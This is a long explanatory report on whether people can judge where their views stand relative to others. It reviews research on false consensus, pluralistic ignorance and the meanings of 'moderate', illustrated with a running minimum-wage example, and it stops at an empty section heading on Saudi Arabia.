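# Self-assessed moderation as evidence: can people tell where their views stand among others' views?

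## What it takes to know where one stands

Self-assessed moderation is a person's judgement that their opinion lies in the middle of the range of opinion on a subject. People often cite it in argument, usually to support the opinion. Philosophers who study knowledge and evidence can ask whether it should count as support. Social psychologists and political scientists have studied the more basic question of how well people can tell where their views lie among other people's.

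Take an ordinary case. Maria and her brother are arguing about the minimum wage. He would abolish it, a friend of theirs would double it, and Maria would raise it a little. "I'm a moderate on this," she says, "so I'm probably about right." In full, her argument has four steps:

1. Maria judges her view to be moderate.
2. So her view probably is moderate.
3. Moderate views are more likely to be right than other views.
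4. So her view is probably right.

There is little reason to doubt that Maria judges herself moderate. Whether moderate views are more likely to be right (step 3) does not depend on Maria. The argument also has a small gap at the end, because a view can be more likely to be right than each of the others without probably being right. If five policies compete, the moderate one could have a 30% chance of being the best and each of the others 17.5%, and the best policy would still probably be one of the other four.

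Some people use "moderate" to mean "sensible", which makes step 3 true by definition, since sensible views are likelier to be right. Karceski (2024), in *Searching for the Center*, a sociology dissertation, examined newspaper articles, books and the statements of political groups, and found that American advocates of the political centre often present it as plain reason or common sense, free of ideology. But if "moderate" means "sensible", Maria can't show that her view is moderate by pointing out that her brother wants less and her friend wants more. She would first have to show that it is sensible, which is what her argument was meant to establish.

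### From "I judge it moderate" to "it is moderate"

To get from step 1 to step 2, Maria has to know her own view, know the spread of opinion among some set of other people, and interpret the whole scale the same way they do. She can misplace herself if she fails at any one of these.

There is some evidence that knowing one's own view is harder than it looks. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked people for their positions on political issues, secretly altered some of the answers, and then invited the participants to discuss them. The participants detected at most 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of them accepted the altered overall score as their own. In a study closer to Maria's situation, *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) had people rate Hillary Clinton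 and Donald Trump in 2016 and then switched ratings to neutral ones. In an online experiment with 498 people, supporters of both candidates accepted and justified the neutral ratings at nearly identical rates. It seems that people will accept a middling opinion as their own even when someone else has supplied it.

That does not mean they have no opinions. A participant may trust the sheet of paper more than their memory, or may care little about the item. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, asked 515 Americans the same policy questions twice, two months apart. Answers to the same question had an average correlation of 0.56 across the two rounds (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one), while answers to different questions had an average correlation of only 0.13. So people hold fairly stable views on single issues, but their view on one issue is a weak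 guide to their views on others. Maria probably knows her view on the minimum wage better than she knows where she stands in politics generally.

Maria also needs to know what other people think. The reference group is the set of people among whom a view counts as moderate or extreme, such as a country, a profession or a family. If its members lined up by the minimum wage they want, lowest first, Maria's percentile would be the percentage of the line ahead of her. For example, if 30% of the group want a lower wage than she does, she is at the 30th percentile. The median is the person in the middle of the line, at the 50th percentile. Maria cannot see this line, so she has to guess at it from the people she knows and what she reads. Such guesses can be wrong because people overestimate how typical their own view is (false consensus), whole groups misjudge what most of their members think (pluralistic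 ignorance), or people misjudge how far apart two sides stand (perceived polarisation).

Even people who know everyone's opinions can differ in how they place those opinions on a scale. Suppose Maria and a neighbour both want a minimum wage of $12. She calls that the middle, and he calls it slightly left. They agree about the wage and differ only in how they use the scale. Survey researchers call this problem differential item functioning, and this report calls it scale-use differences. It can distort the picture of a whole country's opinions. The Good Authority article *How politically moderate are Americans* describes the American public as more polarised once the analysis allows for differences in how people define "liberal", "moderate" and "conservative".

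*A Political Spectrograph* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It compared where Americans placed themselves overall on a scale from liberal to conservative with the average of where they placed themselves on individual issues. The two largely agreed, though the issue averages were slightly more moderate. When people gave the overall rating more than once in the survey, their answers differed by about five points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that people rate themselves consistently, but weaker evidence that they do so accurately, because the ratings being compared come from the same person using the same scale, and someone who reads "liberal" in an unusual way will probably do so each time.

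Most of the research on these questions comes from surveys in the United States and Europe. "Left", "liberal" and "moderate" mean different things in different places, so the findings may not hold everywhere.

### Four senses of "moderate"

Even if Maria had all this knowledge, she would still have to say what she meant, because "moderate" has at least four senses. A view can lie near the median of a reference group. It can lie at the midpoint of a scale, even if few people hold it. A person can hold a mixture of left-wing and right-wing positions that balance out. And a view can be mild, either because it asks for only a small change or because its holder is not very sure of it. The mixture sense applies to a set of opinions, so Maria can't use it to describe her view on the minimum wage alone.

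Karceski gives an invented example that pulls the first three apart. A public chooses among three social policies and three fiscal policies, with this support:

| | More liberal option | Option in between | More conservative option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social policy | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| Fiscal policy | 55% | 25% | 20% |

A moderate in the median sense backs the in-between social policy and the liberal fiscal policy, because those are the median person's positions on the two issues. A moderate in the midpoint sense backs the in-between option on both issues. A moderate by mixture backs the liberal option on one issue and the conservative option on the other. All three can call themselves moderate, but each wants a different pair of policies.

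The midpoint also depends on which options are listed. If a survey offers minimum wages of $0, $7.25, $10, $15 and $20, the middle answer is $10. If it offers $0, $5, $7.25, $10 and $12, the middle answer is $7.25, though nobody has changed their mind. Maria's midpoint came from her brother and her friend, and with a different friend she might have been the radical. Some questions have no midpoint because their options have no obvious order from left to right. Karceski's example is how a government should use the revenue from a carbon price: pay it out to households, cut sales taxes, invest in green energy or invest in carbon capture.

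People who choose the midpoint of a left–right scale also vary in their views. In *Extremism at the center*, Clarke, Eckerle and colleagues (2025) found that 30% of respondents in an Australian election survey and 22% in an American one chose the midpoint. They sorted these people by their answers to other questions. In Australia, 11% were centrists with high trust in the political system, and 27% were centrists with less trust in it. About 29% combined left-wing and right-wing positions. The largest group, 32%, looked like populists, with little trust in politicians, opinions on immigration close to those of the far right, and left-leaning opinions on income inequality. In the American survey, 71% were classed as centrists. That survey labels its midpoint "moderate/middle of the road" and includes an option for people who haven't thought much about the matter, which may keep some non-centrists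 from choosing the middle. Clarke and colleagues call the work exploratory and say that some of their labels fit poorly, so the finding that these people vary is more reliable than the exact shares.

Mildness is different again, because it doesn't imply any particular position relative to other people's views. *What it Means to be a Moderate*, a statement by the advocacy group The Advocates, describes political moderation as a "psychological inclination" and holds that hardly any ideology is likely to be completely right or completely wrong. A person with that inclination could weigh the evidence and reach a view at the 95th percentile while being only 60% sure of it, and someone exactly at the median could be certain.

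### Two hard cases

Daniel is a social worker who wants taxes to stay as they are. About half the people in his country want higher taxes than he does and about half want lower ones, so he is at the median. Among social workers, let's say, 95% want higher taxes. His colleagues see him as well to the right, a national pollster would put him in the middle, and neither is mistaken. He is moderate in the midpoint sense if the options run from a large cut to a large rise, and he is moderate by mildness of degree because he wants no change. Whether he is moderate in the median sense depends on the reference group.

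This matters for the four-step argument because the comparison group can change halfway through. A colleague of Daniel's whose views are at the median of the profession may rightly feel moderate at work. But if the reason for trusting moderate views concerns the middle of the whole country, that reason doesn't apply to her just because she is moderate at work.

Karceski describes a real case of the same kind. In 2021 the American senator Kyrsten Sinema opposed a minimum-wage increase in a COVID relief bill. She had a reputation as a centrist because she voted with Republicans more often than most Democrats did. Yet polls showed that a large majority of the public supported a higher minimum wage. She was near the middle of the Senate but, on this issue, some way from the middle of the electorate.

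The other hard case is a voter who wants the government to take over all health care and also wants to deport every unauthorised immigrant. If the first view is scored as far left and the second as far right, the average lands in the centre. She is moderate only by mixture, since neither view is mild and neither need be near the median. Broockman calls such a voter ideologically mixed. Even if moderate views are likelier to be right, that does not support her view on health care or her view on immigration, and the average of the two is not a view about anything.

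Broockman surveyed Americans on twelve issues, offering seven concrete policies for each that ran from very liberal to very conservative. Most people's answers averaged out close to the centre. But on the typical issue, only 18% chose the moderate policy, and about 45% chose one of the four policies more extreme than either party's usual position. On immigration, 9% chose the moderate policy and 29% chose the most conservative one.

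But people can also give a mix of liberal and conservative answers because they are centrists. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Moderates*, point out that a centrist would oppose raising the minimum wage to $20, which counts as a conservative answer, and would also oppose lowering it to $5, which counts as a liberal one. They built a statistical model to separate centrists from people with an idiosyncratic mix of views and people who answer more or less at random, and applied it to surveys of more than 280,000 Americans. They concluded that many people with mixed answers hold views in the middle of a single left–right dimension, and that a smaller number are mixed in Broockman's sense. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) dispute this in a reply also titled *Moderates*.

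### How much gets through the argument

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of Maria's remark as evidence. It is how many times more probable the remark is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose half of some reference group hold moderate views, in whichever sense Maria has settled on. Suppose also that 60% of those people call themselves moderate, and so do 40% of everyone else in the group. The likelihood ratio of "I'm a moderate" is then 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. If the ratio were 1, the remark would not be evidence either way. With a ratio of 1.5, 60 out of every 100 self-described moderates are moderate, compared with 50 out of every 100 people in the group.

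Suppose that moderate views are right 60% of the time and other views 40% of the time, and that calling a view moderate has no other bearing on whether it is right. These figures are invented and somewhat favorable to Maria. The chance that she is right is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, up from 0.50 before she called her view moderate. If people judged themselves far better, so that 90% of moderates and only 10% of others called their views moderate, the likelihood ratio would be 9 and her chance of being right would be 0.58. However well she knew herself, it could never rise above 0.60, because moderate views are right only 60% of the time in this example.

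## False consensus: taking one's own view as typical

Maria can't see how opinion on the minimum wage is spread across her country, but she knows her own opinion well. If she wants a higher minimum wage and her brother doesn't, she will probably think that more people want one than he does. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect: people who hold a view estimate that it is more common than people who don't hold it do.

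The false consensus effect is a difference between two groups' guesses about how common a view or behavior is, whatever the true figure. Suppose half the country wants a higher minimum wage. If supporters guess that 40% want one and opponents guess 20%, both groups have guessed too low, but there is still a false consensus effect of 20 points. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, make the same point about child abuse. Abusive parents and other parents may both underestimate how common abuse is, and the effect requires only that abusive parents give the higher estimate. So a study that finds the effect has not shown that people overestimate the support for their own views.

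### The sandwich boards

In their best-known experiment, Ross and colleagues asked 80 Stanford undergraduates, who had volunteered for a study of "communication techniques", to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Anyone who refused would still get credit for taking part. The students marked their decision privately on a form, then estimated what percentage of students would agree to wear the sign.

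Of the 80 students, 48 agreed and 32 refused. Those who agreed thought 62% of people would agree, and those who refused thought 33% would, so both groups expected most people to choose as they had. Of the 40 students asked to wear the "Repent" board, 20 agreed and 20 refused, and the two groups' estimates were 40 percentage points apart.

The researchers also gave each of 320 students one of four short stories that ended in a choice. The table shows the results below those for the two boards.

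| Choice | Share who made it | Average estimate by those who made it | Average estimate by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear the "Repent" board | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |
| Wear the "Eat at Joe's" board | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| Let a supermarket use one's remarks in an advertisement | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Pay a speeding fine without contesting it | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
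| Vote to cut back the space programme | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% |

In every row, the people who made the listed choice thought it more common than the others did. But on the term paper and the "Eat at Joe's" board, even they underestimated how common it was. The 20% who preferred a group paper were the most mistaken, estimating that 54% of their peers would prefer one too.

Students also rated the personalities of people who agreed to wear the board and people who refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about those who agreed than about those who refused. Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. If opinions work the same way, Maria may think that her brother's character explains his view, while her own view needs no explanation.

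In another of the studies, 80 students described themselves on 34 either-or items and estimated how other college students would answer. On 32 items, students who chose an answer thought it was more common than students who chose the other answer did, though often only slightly. Supporters of the women's liberation movement thought that 57% of students supported it, and other students thought that 33% did. But students who were left of centre put the left-of-centre share at 60%, and the rest put it at 58%. Perhaps the general political leaning of students was common knowledge, so a student's own politics had little effect on the estimate.

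Mullen and colleagues (1985) later combined 115 tests of the effect in a meta-analysis. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári report in *False Consensus Effect* that it was highly significant and moderate in size, and that it varied with the number of choices people had to make and with whether they made them before or after estimating other people's. A meta-analysis can exaggerate an effect if researchers don't publish failed tests, so direct replications are a useful check. A table in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* shows that Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, reproduced the speeding-fine result. There is little doubt that the effect exists, but researchers dispute whether it is a mistake.

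### Why one's own answer is evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that taking one's own view as typical need not be a mistake. Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, makes the argument with two tourists who have to choose between two foods that neither has tried. The first tourist thinks food A looks better. If asked what the other tourist will choose, he can reasonably answer "A", since the two of them are probably alike in some ways and his own reaction is the only evidence he has.

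A short calculation gives the size of the reasonable adjustment. Let p be the share of a population that would answer "yes" to some question. Someone who knows nothing about p can treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Their best estimate of p is then the average of those values, 1/2.

Now they consider their own answer, which is yes. If p is 0.8, a random member of the population is four times as likely to say yes as if p is 0.2. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, therefore gives each value of p a new weight in proportion to p itself. The weights have to add up to 1 over the whole range, which makes the weight 2p. The new estimate is the average of p with these weights:

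∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

For someone who answers no, the weight is 2(1 − p) and the estimate is 1/3. The two people's estimates differ by 33 points, which is a false consensus effect by the definition above, even though both reasoned correctly and know the same things about everyone else.

Dawes (1999) explains the underlying idea as a correlation. A trait that is common in a group is more likely to turn up in any one member. Correlation works in both directions, so finding the trait in one member, including oneself, is a reason to think it is common.

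The effect should shrink quickly as people learn about others. If k people in a random sample of n say yes, the estimated share of people who would say yes, starting from a uniform prior, is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose Maria would say yes and learns that 10 of 20 randomly chosen people said yes. Counting herself, she has 11 yeses out of 21, so her estimate should be 12/23, or about 52%. Her brother, who would say no, learns the same result. He has 10 yeses out of 21, so his estimate should be 11/23, or about 48%. Their estimates should differ by only about four points because each person's own answer is just one of 21.

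Dawes reexamined the results of Ross and colleagues and argued that the students were right to think their own choices were common. The 29-point gap in the sandwich-board study is slightly smaller than the 33 points that the calculation gives. But the calculation assumes a uniform prior, which suits someone who knows nothing about the group, and students know something about other students. The more they know, the smaller the reasonable gap becomes. It's hard to say how large it should have been in 1977, because nobody measured what the students already knew.

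This is why later researchers looked for a truly false consensus effect, in which people give their own answer more weight than another person's when estimating what a group thinks. Maria's argument with her brother is the smallest possible test. Once each has heard the other, both know of one yes and one no, and if they know nothing else, both should estimate (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 50%. If each still thinks their own side is larger, at least one of them is giving too much weight to their own opinion.

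### Giving oneself too much weight

In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) asked 97 students whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and how many people would agree with it. A computer then showed them the answer of another participant, supposedly picked at random. The students guessed what this person would estimate, and then gave their own estimate again.

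Students who agreed but saw a stranger disagree gave an average final estimate of 59%, while those who disagreed but saw a stranger agree gave 47%. Both groups had one yes and one no, so the two figures should have been about the same. Overall, the students' own answer shifted their final estimates by 21 points, and the stranger's answer shifted them by less than 10. The students expected the stranger's estimate to lean towards the stranger's own answer nearly as much as their estimates leaned towards theirs. They apparently recognised this habit in other people but did not correct for it in themselves.

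In another experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated the percentage of people who had agreed to wear the board. They then revised their estimates after reading that one participant had agreed, then three out of three, then 20 out of 20. At the start, students who would have worn the board gave estimates 20 points higher than students who would not. After 20 out of 20, the averages were 67% and 52%, still 15 points apart. Under Dawes's formula, both averages would have been above 90% and less than five points apart.

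People draw cautious conclusions from samples even when their own choices aren't involved, which explains part of that failure. Krueger and Clement gave 97 other students the same problem with coloured chips from an urn. After 20 blue chips in a row, these students estimated that 84% of the chips were blue, when the right answer was 95%. This caution explains some of the low estimates, but not the gap between the two groups. Students may also have doubted that 20 out of 20 people agreed to wear the board, since that would happen only about twice in a million tries if 52% of people agree.

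Warning people about the effect doesn't seem to help much. In a third experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and estimated how many adults would agree with each. Some first read an explanation of the bias and a request to avoid it, some saw the true percentage after every estimate, and some got both. On all 40 statements, those who agreed gave higher average estimates than those who disagreed, and neither the warning nor the feedback reduced the bias.

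To separate bias from reasonable inference, Krueger and Clement compared each student's answers with that student's errors. A student who reasons well from their own answers will sometimes be wrong, but shouldn't systematically guess too high on the statements they agree with. The average correlation between agreeing with a statement and overestimating how many others agreed was 0.16, which is weak but reliably above zero, so the students relied on their own answers too much. They would still have done worse by ignoring them. Their estimates correlated only slightly with the true percentages (0.07), and that correlation fell to about zero when the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers.

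### Paying for accuracy

Economists often suspect that biases in unpaid questionnaires will shrink when mistakes cost money. Engelmann and Strobel (2001), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, tested people in groups of 16 and paid them for accurate estimates. Participants made simple choices, such as whether to take their payment immediately or wait a month for 10% more. In half of the rounds, they saw the choices of four randomly selected participants and then predicted those of the other 11. Their own choices influenced their predictions less than the choices they saw did, which is the reverse of a truly false consensus effect.

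Engelmann and Strobel (2012), in *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly*, then made the information slightly harder to get. They had already described the experiment in a 2004 working paper, *The False Consensus Effect*. They put 128 students in Bonn into groups of four and gave each student €10. Each student decided whether to start a lottery, which took €2 from every member of the group and gave €10 to one of them at random. The students then estimated how many of the 12 people in three other groups had started one, and earned €15 if they were exactly right.

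Some students learned how many lotteries their own group had started, while others learned only how much money they now had. That amount was enough to work out the number of lotteries, because each lottery cost €2 and each win added €10. For example, a student with €16 must have paid for two lotteries and won one.

In either case, all four members of a group had access to the same facts. If they gave everyone's choice equal weight, those who had started a lottery and those who had not should have made the same estimate on average. When the number was on the screen, nine groups had members who chose differently from one another, and in seven of them the students who had started a lottery gave the lower average estimate. When students had to work out the number, there were ten such groups. In all ten, the students who had started a lottery gave the higher estimate, and in six the difference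 was more than three people out of 12.

The second result is more worrying for Maria. The sum was easy and €15 was a good reward, yet most students seem not to have realised that their payoff contained useful information. They also spent less time on the estimate, 59 seconds on average against 77 for those who saw the number. A third version of the experiment offers some reassurance. Students first guessed how many others in their own group had started a lottery, and their guesses leaned heavily towards their own choice. After they saw the real number, the lean disappeared from their next estimate, even though they had already committed to a guess.

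Ease of access can't explain everything, because Krueger and Clement also showed their students the stranger's answer, and the students still gave it too little weight. Other differences between the two sets of experiments might matter. The students in Bonn earned money for accuracy and learned about real people in the same session, while Krueger and Clement's students earned nothing for accuracy and read about strangers whose answers the researchers had made up. Deciding on a lottery is also less personal than admitting that criticism hurts.

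Financial incentives alone don't seem to eliminate false consensus. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Brett Pelham describes a study by Mullen of an American game show whose contestants estimated how many people in the audience knew the answer to a question. Accurate estimates could win them thousands of dollars in cash and prizes, but contestants who knew an answer consistently overestimated how many others knew it. So the estimates of well-motivated people can be wrong in a predictable direction, though this doesn't show that the contestants gave themselves too much weight, since they had little other evidence about the audience.

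The remaining bias, then, is a tendency to rely on one's own view when better evidence takes some effort to find or recognise. People often correct for this when they have clear facts about the right group in front of them. Everyday politics is more like the Bonn students' harder task. Good polls on the minimum wage may exist, but Maria is unlikely to look them up in the middle of an argument. Some people whose work is close to public opinion make the mistake too. Zubrod and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira in which lobbyists, journalists and other unelected members of the political elite perceived public opinion in ways that reflected their own views.

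*Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports larger effects on questions that people can interpret in different ways. For instance, when asked about "reasonable limits on immigration", one person may think of a small change in visa rules and another of closing the border, and each may assume that the public interprets the question the same way. "Moderate" is also open to interpretation, so people may find it particularly easy to believe that most others share their "moderate" opinion.

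### Feeling rarer than one is

People can also make the opposite mistake, called false uniqueness, and believe their view is rarer than it is. Stern, West and Schmitt (2014) reported in *The Liberal Illusion of Uniqueness* that this depends on a person's politics. In one of their studies, described in UPI's *Liberals report stronger desire for uniqueness than conservatives* (2013), almost 300 people read political statements such as "In general, I support labor unions" and non-political ones such as "I enjoy coffee". They said whether they agreed and estimated how many people of their own political persuasion would share their attitude. Liberals underestimated how much other liberals agreed with them, while moderates and conservatives overestimated agreement within their own groups. Stern and colleagues attributed the difference to liberals' stronger desire to feel unique.

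The finding about liberals did not replicate. *A Replication of Stern, West, and Schmitt (2014) Indicates Less False Consensus* (Blanchar, Alonzo and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study closely, with 1,005 participants and a preregistered plan. Liberals, moderates and conservatives all overestimated agreement within their own group, though liberals did so less than conservatives. So there is no good evidence that liberals generally think their views are rarer than they are.

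In both studies, people who called themselves moderate overestimated how much other moderates agreed with them. This is easy to understand, given how much people at the midpoint of the left–right scale varied in Clarke and colleagues' study. Someone who says "most moderates think as I do" may be wrong even if they have placed themselves correctly.

The form of the question can affect whether a study finds false consensus or false uniqueness. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, asked 104 people about ten characteristics, such as smoking, believing in God and having lacked money for food in the past year. Some estimated the percentage of people who had the characteristic, some the percentage who did not, and some both. Among people who had lacked money for food, the results showed false uniqueness when they estimated only the percentage who had lacked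 it, and false consensus when they estimated only the percentage who had not or gave both figures.

Galesic and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which people base their estimates on the people they know but forget some of those who belong to the category in the question. Suppose half of a woman's acquaintances smoke and she recalls 80% of whichever group she is asked about. If asked how many people smoke, she will say 40%, and if asked how many do not, she will also say 40%, which implies that 60% do. The model does not explain all of the false consensus effect, though, since Ross and colleagues asked for both percentages and required them to add up to 100. In that format, forgetting people from both groups at the same rate makes no difference.

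### False consensus and distrust of politicians

Steiner, Landwehr and Harms (2025), in *False consensus beliefs and populist attitudes*, used a survey in Germany to test whether populist attitudes are more common among people with stronger false consensus beliefs. Populist attitudes are roughly the belief that ordinary people are united against an elite that disregards them. The researchers reasoned that people who overestimate support for their own preferences will see politicians as ignoring the will of the majority, when in fact the majority may want something else.

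They found this association for every component of populist attitudes that they measured, and among people who placed themselves at different points on the left–right scale. People with stronger false consensus beliefs also trusted politics less and were less confident that it responds to them.

The study is observational, so it can't show which belief comes first. Someone who already thinks of "the people" as united has a reason to assume that the people agree with them, and distrust of politicians and published polls might lead to both beliefs. But the result fits people at the centre as well as at the extremes, since many of the Australians Clarke and colleagues found at the midpoint looked like populists. A person can feel close to the ordinary voter and far from every party, and take this as a sign of being in the middle.

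### Where the middle seems to be

On a yes-or-no question, the median person is always on the majority's side. So if you believe that most people agree with you, you believe that you are on the same side as the median person. In the "Repent" experiment, the students who said yes and the students who said no both believed this, though the 40 students had split evenly.

Dawes's defence of this reasoning does not make its conclusion useful to a listener. Suppose the public divides 70 to 30 on some question, and everybody judges the majority mainly by their own answer. Everyone will say, "Most people agree with me," and 70% of them will be right. But people on both sides are equally likely to say it, so the remark has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help a listener tell which side the speaker is on. Maria's belief that she is typical may be a reasonable guess from her own opinion, but then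 it isn't further evidence about where that opinion lies.

When opinions vary by degree, false consensus draws a person's estimate of the median towards their own position. Suppose, for example, that each person's estimate is two-thirds the true median and one-third their own position, and that the median person wants a minimum wage of $12. Someone who wants $15 will put the median at $13 and think they are $2 above it, when they are $3 above it. Someone who wants $6 will put it at $10 and think they are $4 below it, when they are $6 below it. Both know which side of the middle they are on but underestimate how far they are from it.

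This makes the middle look larger than it is. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve, and "moderate" means within half a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out opinions are) of the median. About 38% of people are then moderate. In the model, the 55% of people within three-quarters of a standard deviation of the median will think they are moderate. Everyone who is moderate will say so, and about 30% of those who say so will be wrong. The one-third weight is invented, and none of the experiments above directly measured the pull on a median. A smaller weight would produce fewer mistakes of the same kind.

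The model also implies that the error grows with distance from the middle, which fits what Krueger and Clement found. Students with unusual answers relied on their own answers as much as students with typical ones did, so their bias was the largest. In an example from Pelham, 30% of a sample of college students believed that technologically advanced aliens exist. Those students thought that about 60% of their peers agreed with them, so they mistook a minority view for a majority one. The error is smallest for a person exactly at the median, because leaning towards their own position doesn't pull their estimate away from the median.

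But the false consensus effect doesn't always make people feel more typical than they are, because those who hold a view and those who don't can be wrong in the same direction about how common it is. If 60% of a group hold a view, and those who hold it guess that 40% do while the others guess 25%, there is a false consensus effect of 15 points. Yet both groups believe that only a minority hold the view.

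## Pluralistic ignorance: when a group misjudges its own opinion

Sometimes most members of a group hold a view, but people on both sides of the question think that few do. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a mistaken belief that a group's members share about what most of the group thinks. According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review article, the members feel sure they know where the group stands. One person can't make this error alone. If Maria thinks that hardly anyone in her town wants a higher minimum wage, and her neighbours know that most people do, she has made a mistake, but the town isn't in pluralistic ignorance. That would require her neighbours to make the same mistake.

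A confusing lecture can produce pluralistic ignorance on a small scale. The lecturer asks for questions, but nobody raises a hand for fear of looking stupid. Each student takes the others' silence as a sign that they understood, so every student may be lost and think they are the only one.

The social psychologist Floyd Allport described the idea in 1924 as an "illusion of universality of opinions". He reasoned that people need to know how those around them usually feel and act, but have to infer it from limited information that can mislead them. Allport and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in a 1931 book. In a survey of college students, Katz found that most white fraternity members had no personal objection to admitting members of racial minorities, yet most consistently voted to keep them out. The survey also helped explain these votes, because it showed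 that the students who favored admission were a majority but believed they were a minority.

Another of Allport's students, Richard Schanck, found something similar in a small community he called Elm Hollow. *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes the study. One church leader, "Mrs. Salt", spoke up often for her conservative views, and people rarely contradicted her in public. In interviews, church members said they thought other members privately agreed with Mrs. Salt much more than they themselves did. Katz and Schanck later described such cases as ones where "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes". The idea attracted little research for decades. PsycINFO, a database of psychology publications, has 13 entries for the term from the five decades after Allport introduced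 it, fewer than it has for 2022 alone.

### Drinking at Princeton

The best-known later work is Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's four studies of student drinking, published in 1993. In the first, Princeton undergraduates rated how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits and estimated how comfortable the average undergraduate was. On the whole, they rated themselves much less comfortable than the average student.

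Although any one student can be less comfortable than average, the students as a whole can't be, because the average of their own ratings is the average student's rating. So if the sample is representative, the size of the group's mistake is the difference between the students' average rating of their own comfort and their average estimate of the average student's comfort.

Prentice and Miller then checked two other explanations. The students had always rated themselves first, which might have affected their second answer, and "the average student" is vague. In the second study, half of the students answered in the opposite order, and all of the students compared themselves with their friends. They thought they were less comfortable than their friends too.

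The other two studies looked at the consequences. Prentice and Miller questioned second-year students in September and again in December, and found that men's own attitudes had moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, while women's had not. Prentice and Miller also asked students about a new campus ban on kegs. Students thought the average student disliked the ban more than they did. Those who felt out of step were less willing to join a protest against the ban, and they said they were less likely to attend reunions or give money to the university.

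In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) asked new students at Princeton the same two questions, on a scale from 1 (not at all comfortable) to 11 (very comfortable). The 143 students who also answered a follow-up rated their own comfort at 6.98 on average and guessed 7.76 for the average student. The error of about 0.8 points is modest compared with the spread of the students' own ratings (a standard deviation of about 2.7). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a student with exactly average comfort would think that about 61% of students were more comfortable, when the true figure is 50%. Prentice and Miller had also found that students overestimated how alike their peers were, which would make the same student feel even further from the middle.

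Four to six months later the error had shrunk. The two averages were 7.06 and 7.31, and among men they were almost equal, at 7.05 and 7.12. The men's own ratings had barely changed since September, so the gap narrowed because their guesses had improved. In their first weeks, about half of the students had discussed pluralistic ignorance, and the others had discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. The error shrank about equally in both groups, so the discussion of pluralistic ignorance doesn't seem to have made the guesses more accurate. It may have changed behavior, though, since students who took part in it reported about three drinks a week and the others about five.

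Studies like these depend on honest answers. If students understate their own comfort with heavy drinking, their average will be too low, and some of the apparent mistake will come from those answers. The drinking studies can't rule this out, but a later study in Saudi Arabia tested for it directly.

### Conformity, concealment and false consensus

Conformity means changing what one does or thinks to match other people. Katz's fraternity members conformed when they voted to exclude minorities, but they would have conformed just as much if they had been right about their fellow members' views. Pluralistic ignorance can also exist without conformity, as it did among the second-year women at Princeton, who misjudged the norm and did not move towards it.

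People can also hide their opinions without misjudging anyone else's. Suppose everyone in a dictatorship praises the leader in public but despises him in private, and everyone knows this. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private one. There is no pluralistic ignorance here, because nobody is wrong about what the others think. But hiding opinions often leads to pluralistic ignorance. If people keep quiet about a view because they think others condemn it, each may conclude that hardly anyone shares it.

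A group can show pluralistic ignorance and false consensus at once, even though they can look like opposites, because the two terms describe different comparisons. Suppose 70% of a group support a policy, and supporters guess on average that 55% do, while opponents guess on average that 40% do. The false consensus effect is the 15-point difference between the supporters' and opponents' guesses. Pluralistic ignorance is the 19.5-point difference between the true figure and the whole group's average guess, which is 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 40 = 50.5%.

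Either one can also occur alone, as two more invented cases for the same group show.

| | Supporters' guess | Opponents' guess | Difference between them | Group's average guess | Error against the true 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both effects | 55% | 40% | 15 points | 50.5% | 19.5 points too low |
| False consensus only | 76% | 56% | 20 points | 70% | none |
| Pluralistic ignorance only | 50% | 50% | none | 50% | 20 points too low |

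The figures in the middle row assume that everyone knows the true share, 70%, but gives their own answer a weight of one-fifth, counting a yes as 100% and a no as 0%. Supporters then guess 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 76%, and opponents guess 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 0 = 56%. Supporters are 6 points too high and opponents 14 points too low, but there are more supporters, so the errors cancel out and the average guess is 70%. So if people only lean towards their own answers, and all lean equally, the group's average guess is correct. Pluralistic ignorance requires something that moves both sides' guesses in the same direction, such as a noisy minority or a general habit of guessing close to 50%.

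### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

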